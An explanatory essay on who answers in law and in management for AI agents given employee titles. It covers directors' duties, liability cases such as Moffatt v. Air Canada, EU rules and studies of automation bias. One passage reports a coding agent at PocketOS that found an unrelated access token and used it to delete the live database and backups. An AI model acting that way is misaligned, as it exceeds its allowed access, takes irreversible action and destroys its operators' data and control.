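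Under the business judgment rule, courts usually defer to directors' business decisions, presuming that the directors acted in good faith and with adequate information. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that this deference depends on a human having exercised judgment, which is no longer a safe assumption when algorithms in effect determine some decisions. Their argument is strongest against a board that approves whatever its software recommends. A board that questions the finance director about the software's figures before voting has still exercised judgment, so it should probably keep the presumption.

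### Could the word "employee" protect the directors?

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on information from any "other person", such as an outside accountant, if the company selected that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the person's expertise.

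Suppose Heath Ledger, an AI agent, reports to the board that the company has no overdue bills. The directors spend the spare cash on buying a competitor, then discover $30 million in unpaid invoices. If a human employee had presented the report, section 141(e) would give the directors a good defense. They might try to use the same defense here by producing the organizational chart that lists Heath Ledger as an employee.

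The argument that an AI agent counts as an "employee" has some support. The section that protects directors who rely on employees doesn't define the term. The legislature expressly limited directorships to natural persons in section 141(b) but didn't repeat that limit for employees. The rule's purpose also supports the argument, because directors of a large company can't check its figures themselves, and a thoroughly tested agent may count invoices more accurately than a new clerk. A rule that protects reliance on the clerk but not on the agent could push directors toward the less accurate source.

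The arguments against them are stronger. The section lists officers, employees and committees, then adds "or by any other person", which implies that officers and employees are persons too. Mojica argues that AI systems don't fit any of the categories, because they can't bear responsibility or explain the limits of their methods. She adds that in every case so far, directors had relied on information from humans. An AI system can't give sworn assurances or face sanctions for misconduct. A company can dismiss or sue an employee who misleads the board, so even when the law protects the directors, someone can still be held responsible for the report.

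Another objection comes from the section's wording, which requires careful selection only of the "other person", not of officers and employees. If a job title were enough to make software an employee, a board could avoid that requirement by giving its software one. A court would be unlikely to allow this, because it would most benefit directors who had taken the least care in choosing the system.

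California's rule gives directors less room to justify relying on AI by calling it an employee. According to JD Supra, directors may rely on officers or employees whom they believe "to be reliable and competent in the matters presented". Even if a California court accepted software as an employee, the directors would still need to believe it was reliable and competent in those matters.

Directors probably don't need the label. A ledger is a company record even when software adds up the columns, so an agent's list of payments may fall under "records of the corporation". That argument is weaker for the agent's forecasts and recommendations. The directors could also have the chief financial officer check the agent's report and present it as her own. An article on Mondaq likewise concludes that a board's reliance "has to run through the humans who use and validate AI". Having her present the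 report would not help directors who knew that she had merely forwarded it, because they must still rely on it in good faith.

Even without the protection of section 141(e), directors are liable only if shareholders prove that they breached a duty. The Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that a company's charter can also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty.

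### The duty to keep watching

Under Delaware law, a board that delegates work must still make some effort to find out how the work is going. The leading case is *Caremark*, decided by the state's Court of Chancery in 1996. Shareholders of a healthcare company claimed that its directors should have known employees were breaking a law against paying for patient referrals. The court set a very demanding test for such claims, under which directors who don't know about employees' misconduct are liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight that shows a lack of good faith.

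The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in *Stone* and described two ways directors can fail it. They can utterly fail to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In either case, they are liable only if they knew they weren't doing their duty.

*Stone* concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions linked to a fraud. The bank's controls had been inadequate. But the board had assigned the reporting to particular staff and departments, received annual presentations and had a committee that reviewed compliance every quarter. The court upheld the dismissal of the case because a bad outcome doesn't prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

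Shareholders did better in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2019. Three people had died after eating contaminated Blue Bell ice cream. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular process for hearing about it and no schedule for discussing it. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, inspections and audits, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The court held that none of this amounted to a board-level system for monitoring food safety, which was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker. It allowed the claim to proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable.

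A company with AI employees could easily make Blue Bell's mistake. An organizational chart shows who manages Heath Ledger, but directors won't learn about the agent's errors from it. That may matter little at a furniture maker, where late invoices seldom endanger the company, but it could be much more serious at a bank whose agents check payments.

The Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that officers also have a duty of oversight, usually within their own area. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. He had to make a good-faith effort to obtain the information he needed for his job, and to address warning signs or report them to the chief executive and the board. Like directors, he could be liable only if he acted in bad faith.

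The claim against him survived that ruling but never went to trial. Five weeks later, the court dismissed the lawsuit, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). The dismissal rested on the rule that shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must first ask its board to sue, or show why asking would be futile.

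The McDonald's oversight duty would apply to a chief financial officer who puts the AI agent Heath Ledger in charge of invoices. It wouldn't ordinarily apply to the manager who approves the agent's packets, because she is an employee, not an officer. Her boss can discipline her under ordinary employment rules. Most of the evidence on checking and blame concerns managers like her, but the best-known oversight cases concern people several levels above her.

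In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI changes how directors prove good faith but not the *Caremark* standard. Directors can't consciously ignore a warning that the software never produced, but they may be acting in bad faith if they learn that the software is missing problems and do nothing. Signs that it is missing problems include a sudden fall in the number of alerts and whistleblower complaints that contradict its results. Matera cites *Stone* as a case where liability depended on a failure to respond to repeated violations, although the directors there won.

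Mojica worries that the standard is too lenient. She imagines that Caremark's board had used AI to detect illegal payments and that it caught only 40% of them. Because the directors had a system, they might escape liability while shareholders bore the loss. She is probably right about the outcome, at least until someone tells the directors about the missed payments. The same would be true if human compliance staff had missed 60% of the payments.

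How Delaware's judges will apply these rules to AI is still uncertain. As of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a *Caremark* claim about AI oversight, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

### Delegation in Britain and Australia

British law puts more weight on each director's own judgment and competence. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They can take advice, including from software, but a director who does whatever the software recommends is arguably not exercising independent judgment. Section 174 requires the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the director's position, and the standard rises if the director has special knowledge. A former software engineer on the board might therefore have to ask harder questions about an agent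 than her colleagues do.

The main British case on supervising a delegate arose from the collapse of Barings in 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid losses that destroyed the bank. Spinellis explains in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office that recorded the trades, and that unclear reporting lines left nobody clearly responsible for supervising him.

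In *Re Barings plc (No 5)*, the High Court disqualified three former Barings directors from managing companies. The judge, Jonathan Parker, held that directors may delegate work and trust their delegates to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise them and keep learning enough about the business to do so. How much supervision a director owes depends on the facts, including the director's own role.

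A board that let an AI agent both pay invoices and keep the only record of its payments would be hard to defend. Leeson had a name, a title and a place in the bank's hierarchy, and none of them made up for the missing supervision. *Barings* is an imperfect guide, though, because Leeson was deliberately deceiving people who could have questioned him. Spinellis points out that people have learned to recognize evasion and inexperience in other people, but not an AI agent's fluent reasoning from a false premise. That seems a reason to check records more and rely less on interviewing the agent.

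Australia's Corporations Act 2001 deals with delegation more explicitly. Unless the company's constitution provides otherwise, section 198D lets directors delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". Under section 190, each director is responsible for what the delegate does, as if the directors had done it themselves. A director can avoid this responsibility by showing that she reasonably believed the delegate would follow directors' duties and was reliable and competent. Her belief that the delegate was reliable and competent must also have been in good faith, and she must have made proper inquiries if the circumstances called for them.

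As in Delaware, the words "any other person" suggest that an employee has to be a person. If so, directors who give Heath Ledger the power to make payments are using a machine to exercise their own power, not delegating it under section 198D, and the defense in section 190 isn't available. If a court did accept the agent as a delegate, the directors would be responsible for its acts by default, and to use the defense they would need good evidence that it was competent. The label "employee" could therefore give Australian directors a defense they would otherwise lack, but only if they had done the testing a careful board would do anyway.

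### Software with a seat in the boardroom

A few organizations have gone further than employee titles and announced that an AI system was joining their board.

| System | Organization | Announced role | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL, 2014 | Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong | Board member | Not a director, and the firm treated it as an observer |
| Aiden Insight, 2024 | International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi | Board observer | No vote |
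| SKAI, 2025 | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund | Independent board member with a vote | Doubtful, because Kazakh company law reserves board seats for natural persons |

Hong Kong law didn't recognize VITAL as a director, although news reports called it the first AI director. The firm's human directors agreed not to make any investment that VITAL's analysis didn't support. This gave the software something close to a veto, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms it had real authority but no formal authority. If VITAL had blocked a good investment, the directors who had agreed to follow it would have had to explain why.

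Aiden Insight is accurately called an observer. It can supply analysis during a meeting but doesn't decide anything, and the directors are free to ignore it.

SKAI is a harder case because Samruk-Kazyna announced that SKAI would vote. Unless a special rule exempts the fund from ordinary company law, SKAI can't legally be a board member. The human directors could still agree to count its output as a vote. But if they split evenly and SKAI's vote broke the tie, a court might find that the board hadn't made a valid decision.

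Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a director is any person who occupies the position of director, "by whatever name called", so a court looks at what someone does rather than at their title. The rule covers only persons, so software can't count as a director, however influential it is. But the rule might apply to a human who controlled the software's recommendations while the official board obediently followed them.

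### Employers pay for employees, but software isn't one

Suppose a dispatcher at a delivery company sends out a truck that he knows has faulty brakes, and the truck injures a cyclist. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, the company must compensate the cyclist even if it chose, trained and supervised the dispatcher perfectly. The cyclist has to show that the dispatcher committed a legal wrong (a "tort") and did so in the course of his job. In 2020, for example, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons wasn't vicariously liable for an employee who leaked his colleagues' payroll data to get back at the company.

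If an AI employee makes the same mistake with the truck, the doctrine doesn't apply, because software has no legal duty of care and so can't commit the tort for which the employer would pay. Software isn't an agent in the legal sense either. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

The cyclist must therefore show that the company itself was careless, perhaps because it hadn't tested the system or had ignored earlier mistakes. She might also sue the developer over a defective product. If the company took every reasonable precaution, she may lose a claim she would have won against the employer of a careless human. In that respect, a company can reduce its liability by replacing a person with software, whatever it calls the software.

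Nguyen and colleagues note that some scholars want to close this gap by making companies responsible for their software as employers are for their staff. The argument is that a company that profits from replacing its dispatcher shouldn't also pass the cost of accidents on to cyclists. But it's hard to decide which of the software's mistakes the company should pay for. Employers pay only for accidents their staff wrongfully cause, so a court would need some equivalent of carelessness for software. It might ask whether a reasonably careful dispatcher would have sent the truck out.

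Contracts pose less of a problem. If Heath Ledger accepts a supplier's offer, American statutes on electronic transactions allow a contract to form even if no human reviewed the deal. The statutes call such software an "electronic agent", but this does not make it a legal agent with duties of its own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists an AI agent making a contract outside its authority among the risks that directors in Singapore should address, since the company may be bound by the contract.

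### Air Canada and its chatbot

The best-known attempt to avoid responsibility for software was Air Canada's, in a dispute over a few hundred Canadian dollars. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the week. The airline refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow applications after travel.

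Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website, for which the airline was responsible.

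The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of what Air Canada's argument implied. It is often attributed to the airline itself, including in a BBC article that the California Senate later quoted. The argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are usually liable for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work.

Moffatt won his claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt the $650.88 overpaid for two tickets, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

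The Moffatt decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, failing even to supply the contract terms it relied on. Moffatt also had to show that the airline had been careless, so another company might escape liability by proving that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and that the error was rare. The case is good evidence that blaming the chatbot is a bad defense, but it doesn't make companies liable for everything their software outputs.

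### California's ban on one excuse

California has turned a similar principle into a statute. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

Before the law passed, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had used the argument successfully, and it gave Air Canada as an example of one that had tried. The law was therefore a precaution. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system worked. The final text addresses this concern by allowing evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether others share the fault.

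A delivery company in California therefore can't defend itself by claiming its AI dispatcher acted on its own. The cyclist must still prove her case, and the company can still argue that the brakes had nothing to do with the accident, that nobody could have foreseen the failure, or that the developer or the cyclist was partly to blame. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail". One group that supported it called it "a small step". The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted", which seems about right.

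The law also leaves open how the remaining parties divide the fault. When told that an AI system can't be at fault, some mock jurors moved its share to the victim or the user. An employee who used the agent at work may be blamed in the same way, but her employer will usually have to pay for her careless mistakes under vicarious liability. So a company that persuades a court that its human reviewer should have caught the error may only be establishing its own liability.

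Blaming the developer is more useful to the company. Nguyen and colleagues report that in certain discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault between developers and the companies that use their systems, according to how much each contributed. In other cases, how much blaming the developer helps depends largely on whether the state makes each defendant pay only its own share. Suppose a court finds the developer 70% at fault for a $100,000 injury and the delivery company 30%, and the developer is bankrupt. If defendants pay only their own shares, the cyclist gets $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $100,000 from the delivery company.

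### Europe's rules on defective software and human oversight

A new European Union directive on product liability applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the person has shown that it is likely. Courts can also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when they decide whether it is defective. Manufacturers will therefore find it harder to argue that nobody could have predicted what a learning system would do, which is the kind of unpredictability that worried Matthias.

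The directive would do little for the victims of a bad invoice agent. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. A supplier that Heath Ledger pays late would have no claim under it, and neither would a business whose customer database an agent deletes. The directive also mainly concerns manufacturers, though a company that substantially modifies a product can count as one. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI.

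The directive gives some weight to how a manufacturer presents its product, because this affects how safe people are entitled to expect it to be. If a vendor markets an agent as an experienced colleague who needs no supervision, a claimant might quote the advertisement in court. Calling the agent a "teammate" would probably have much less effect, because the word alone implies very little about safety.

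The EU's AI Act tries to prevent harm by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, a company that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager who appears on the organization chart as the agent's boss but can't stop it would not meet that standard.

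These duties don't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. Classification under the Act depends on what a system does, so an agent that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk whether its owner calls it "Emma from HR" or "screening module". An agent that only matches invoices to purchase orders would normally fall outside the high-risk rules, even if it appears on the finance team's organization chart.

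### What a title can prove

None of these rules makes an AI system answerable because it has a job title. If managers feel that an AI employee is partly responsible, creating an accountability wedge, a court still can't collect that share from the agent. But giving an agent a title also produces documents, which may matter a great deal when someone has to prove how well the company supervised it.

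Some of this evidence would help the company. CLS Blue Sky Blog lists regular performance reviews, documented testing and clearly assigned responsibility as possible evidence of directors' good faith. A company that treats Heath Ledger as an employee may have all of these, including a job description that limits the agent's work. An organizational chart with one named supervisor also avoids the confusion at Barings. But a company could keep the same records for "invoice software, version 3", and a judge would have no reason to give them less weight.

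The same documents can hurt the company. Suppose Heath Ledger's monthly reviews record in March, April and May that it missed duplicate invoices, and the chief financial officer reads them and does nothing. She can no longer plead ignorance, and the reviews begin to resemble the red flags in the McDonald's case. If the job description forbids payments above $10,000 but the software allows them, the gap suggests that the company knew what limit it needed and failed to enforce it. A chat log in which people ask why Kevin made a mistake, but never who configured Kevin, would weaken the company's claim that it investigated.

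A title can matter more directly when outsiders see it. A company can be bound by a human representative who exceeds his authority if the company's own conduct led the other side to believe he had that authority. Software isn't a representative in that sense, but a court might reason similarly about a supplier who receives a promise from "Heath Ledger, Senior Accounts Payable Specialist". The title makes it more reasonable for the supplier to believe that the company will honor the promise, so the company may find it harder to disown. Moffatt also had to show reasonable reliance, and succeeded even though neither side mistook the chatbot for an employee.

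## Ways to keep a person answerable, and how well they have been tested

Management writers disagree about whether comparing AI agents with employees is useful inside a company. Harvard Business Review published two articles in March 2026 recommending that companies manage agents like members of staff, and one in May advising against treating them as employees. Both sides recommend many of the same practices, few of which anyone has tested.

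### Three articles in one magazine

In *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members*, Telang, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out that an agent that can send payments or change customer records might do something wrong, not just say something wrong, as software that drafts emails might. Companies already limit that risk with human staff by giving each person a role, a spending limit, a supervisor and rules for when to ask for help, and Telang and colleagues want the same for agents. Fuller separately recommends that companies introduce agents gradually and measure them against clear performance standards.

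Kropp and colleagues object to the comparison because of how it affects the people around the agent. But Kropp told Rogelberg that he isn't telling companies to stop naming agents or to keep them off the organizational chart. He wants companies that name agents or put them on the chart to expect people's behavior to change, and to manage that change. He also wants agents to have clearly defined roles and a human to be responsible for the process. Telang and colleagues also want clear internal ownership of each agent, and they tell leaders that "you will be accountable for their actions".

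Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. Kropp says there are no performance reviews for AI because it is just software, while Fuller recommends evaluating it regularly. A finance team that tests its invoice agent on 200 old invoices every month is following Fuller's advice, and Kropp would presumably object only if the team called the test a performance review.

Even within BCG, where Kropp works, people disagree. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), a report from BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review, says companies "need to treat agents as workers" to get the full benefit.

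The two sides are mostly talking about different people. A leader who thinks of an agent as a new hire may remember to limit its spending. A manager who hears the same description may feel that the agent is responsible for its own mistakes. The managers' experiment tested only the effect on managers, and found it only at companies with AI on the organizational chart. Nobody has tested whether leaders who think of agents as staff set tighter limits. A company could get any such benefit without much of the risk by comparing the agent to a new hire when it writes the agent's permissions, but not on the screen where managers approve the agent's work.

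Telling managers to supervise an agent as they would a person may not work either. Wiles and colleagues describe AI employees as "not monitored like human subordinates" in a later version of their paper, quoted with O'Donnell's article.

### A named owner

Wiles told HCAMag that every agent should be "owned by a person" whom the company holds responsible if the agent does something wrong. For Heath Ledger, the invented invoice agent, the owner might be the head of accounts payable, who would receive its error reports, approve changes to its instructions and explain its failures to the finance director.

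No experiment has compared agents that have a named owner with agents that don't. Naming an owner could even make reviewers less careful, because the owner and the reviewer are often different people. A marketing manager who receives one of Heath Ledger's packets might assume that the head of accounts payable is responsible for any mistake in it, and so feel less responsible for checking it. Critics fear that calling an agent an "employee" has the same effect. A company that names an owner therefore also needs to say who answers for each approval.

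The case for naming a responsible person depends on whether people check automated work more carefully when they are accountable for it. Psychologists began studying this in aviation long before language models existed.

*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, though they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right. Students with the aid still performed better overall, because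 it was usually correct.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability would reduce such errors among professional pilots. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. When the researchers reanalyzed the results, they found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable.

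Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). When they made people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, those people missed fewer events and followed less bad advice. One likely reason for the difference is that airline pilots already answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Finance managers may be more like the pilots, because they already answer for budgets. If so, a memo naming them as accountable might change less than the 2000 study suggests.

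Recent experiments with AI advice have mostly used rewards rather than making people answer to a demanding boss. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people asked for advice less often and answered more accurately. But access to the AI still made them much less willing to say they didn't know.

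In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), incentives also reduced overreliance on AI advice and improved how well people and AI performed together. The researchers attribute part of this overreliance to how organizations reward people. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' model, workers skip checks because they have less at stake than their employer.

Both studies suggest that naming an owner will matter more if being named has consequences for that person. If the head of accounts payable earns her bonus for paying invoices quickly, naming her as the owner of the AI agent Heath Ledger gives her little reason to slow down. But neither study required people to explain themselves to anyone, which is central to Bovens's definition of accountability.

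### Minimum review standards

A company can also specify what a review must include. For example, managers might have to open the purchase order for every invoice above $10,000 and for a random tenth of the others, and type in the amount it shows. The review then depends less on how responsible a manager feels. Wiles and colleagues recommend review standards but didn't test any.

The closest test is a 2024 field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture, in which researchers gave business research staff a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in text from a language model. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the highlighting could make people more accurate without significantly increasing the time they took. The researchers varied the amount of highlighting, and Fortune (2024) reports that a medium amount gave the best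 balance between accuracy and speed.

Highlighting is also an automated aid, though. The students in Skitka's study missed many more events when they had an aid that failed to announce them, and a manager who relies on highlights might miss an error that isn't highlighted. A rule requiring her to check the purchase order avoids this problem, because she looks at the original whether or not the software has flagged anything.

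Standards also take time to meet. A manager with 300 packets to approve in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can do 75. If the company tells her to check all 300 properly but doesn't hire anyone to help, she will have to break the rule. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* makes a similar point about workplaces with tight deadlines and productivity targets, where people gradually stop examining the software's output and accept it routinely.

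Companies could cheaply test whether a standard works. A finance department, for example, could slip in a few fake invoices each month and count how many the managers catch. It should also follow the recommendation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) to review cases where people agreed with the system as well as those where they overruled it. If a company investigates only disagreements, managers learn that agreeing is safer.

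### Limits on passing the work to someone else

Wiles and colleagues want standards that also stop managers from escalating work instead of checking it themselves. The strictest version would cap how many second reviews a manager can request. A milder version would require managers to record what they have checked and what concerns them before escalating the work.

The managers' experiment didn't test a cap on requests for help or a rule requiring a written reason for them, because its reward tickets encouraged people who needed help to ask for it. A cap could do harm, because most of the managers missed more than half of the errors. Asking for a written reason seems safer, since it discourages a manager from passing on work she hasn't read but still lets her ask for help.

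Second reviewers may help less than companies expect. In another of her NASA studies, Skitka compared people working alone with crews of two. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid didn't announce and to follow its wrong advice. But the crew members worked side by side, whereas a second manager usually opens the document later and might look at it afresh.

Skitka also trained people to recognize automation bias. They followed wrong advice less often after the training, but they missed just as many events that the system had not flagged. This matters for the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on overseers watching for automation bias. A manager with such training might reject a bad recommendation from Heath Ledger and still overlook a discrepancy that its memo left out.

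### Calling it a tool

Tool language is the only one of these remedies that a randomized experiment has tested on managers reviewing office documents. It seemed to help only at companies with AI on the organizational chart, and even there it isn't clear that changing the words would be enough, because the tool description also told managers that they had drafted the documents themselves. If a company renames the agent Heath Ledger "invoice software" but it still sends managers finished packets they had no part in making, they may still feel that they are reviewing someone else's work. Nobody has yet tested the effect of calling an agent a tool after staff already know it by name. But the change takes little effort, so weak evidence may be enough to justify trying it.

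In *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame* (Smith, 2026), Kathy Gersch, chief executive of the consulting firm Kotter, says the naming question is a symptom of deeper decisions about accountability and communication. She thinks the way leaders describe agents affects how critically staff examine the agents' output, but she considers it more urgent for companies to explain what an agent is for and involve staff in introducing it. She offers experience rather than a test, and her firm sells advice on managing change.

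### An identity and a spending limit

Many companies let agents work through a shared "service account", a login for software. Such an account may have broad access to several systems. Telang and colleagues give the example of a customer service representative whom the system blocks from refunding more than $500 without approval. An agent using the shared account might not be subject to that limit and could issue a $5,000 credit in one step. Telang and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own login, with only the permissions its task requires, and recording every action under that login.

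They also want ordinary software to check an agent's proposed action against fixed rules before carrying it out. For Heath Ledger, the software might block any payment without a matching purchase order, even if both the agent and the manager have approved it. Companies would begin with agents that only draft text or answer questions, then allow actions that a person confirms, and finally let an agent act alone within narrow limits. Telang and colleagues call this an "autonomy ladder" and note that many successful companies stay on its lower rungs.

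Unlike the other remedies, a spending limit doesn't depend on how people feel about the agent. If the software enforces the limit, a $5,000 refund that exceeds it fails whether the agent is called Kevin or "refund module". Telang and colleagues support the rest of their program with examples of failures and of careful companies, but they don't compare companies that followed the program with companies that didn't.

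An incident in April 2026 shows how easily an agent can get around these controls when they are incomplete. A coding agent was doing a routine job in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent had a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token (a kind of password for software), found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the company's live database and the backups.

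A separate login for the agent would not have prevented this, because the agent used another credential, a token left in a file. PocketOS also needed to keep that token out of the agent's reach or limit what it could do. Aquino first writes that the founder, Jeremy Crane, accidentally deleted the database, then adds that "more precisely" his AI agent did. Both descriptions are accurate, and a record of the agent's actions wouldn't give a reason to prefer one. The record would show who had left the token in the file only if the company also recorded that.

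Tying an agent's identity to a person helps only if the company chooses the right person. Microsoft requires each agent to have a sponsor but not a technical owner, so a company could have someone to question about a faulty agent but nobody assigned to repair it.

### When the owner becomes a scapegoat

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked a panel of experts about the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog post about the results, reports that 72% of the 29 respondents (21 people) agreed. Five disagreed and three were neutral.

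Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" helps companies and governments avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement and argued that such governance doesn't necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would rule out treating agents as autonomous for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine for others.

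The poll recorded these 29 people's opinions about autonomy, not titles. A company can call Heath Ledger an accounts payable specialist and still require a human to approve every payment.

The article about the panel recommends naming a human who is accountable for every decision, and governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys the agent. SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two, because a company can name someone on a form much more easily than it can share responsibility among everyone who shaped the system. When something fails, a court or a newspaper will look for the named person first. That person may be an employee who didn't design the agent, can't inspect it and had little power to stop it, which would put her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

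Workplace research gives this objection some support. The loan officers interviewed by Lee and colleagues had to defend decisions they hadn't made. SmarterArticles also describes a field study by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. When employees couldn't keep learning from the people they explained the AI's decisions to, the duty to explain those decisions tended to become pressure to accept them. Making someone answerable can therefore weaken oversight as well as being unfair to her.

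The usual reply is that a company must give people authority along with responsibility. London Business School's *Who's in charge* describes meaningful oversight as giving people the time, authority and understanding to stop an AI system when necessary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes a similar condition, called "tracing", which requires that the system's behavior be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. A manager who can't change Heath Ledger's instructions doesn't meet that condition for an error the instructions caused, even if her name is on the form.

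A person also needs authority before the decision is made. Stuff (2026), a South African technology magazine, points out that people often become involved only after a price looks wrong or a customer complains. They can then correct the result but not the decision. To prevent this, Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents recommends that companies define checkpoints at which a human must approve what the agent does. Like the other advice, the framework rests more on reasoning than on trials.

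For invoices, the reply means dividing responsibility according to what each person controls. The manager answers for the packets she had time to read. The head of accounts payable answers for the agent's instructions and overall error rate, and needs the power to switch the agent off. The finance director answers for how many packets each manager receives. If a forged invoice gets through because a manager had 90 seconds to check it, the finance director bears more responsibility than the manager.

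No published experiment has tested whether dividing responsibility this way makes people check more or makes others blame them more fairly. It may not increase checking, because the students in Skitka's study had accurate instruments and full authority to ignore the aid, and they still followed its bad advice about two-thirds of the time.
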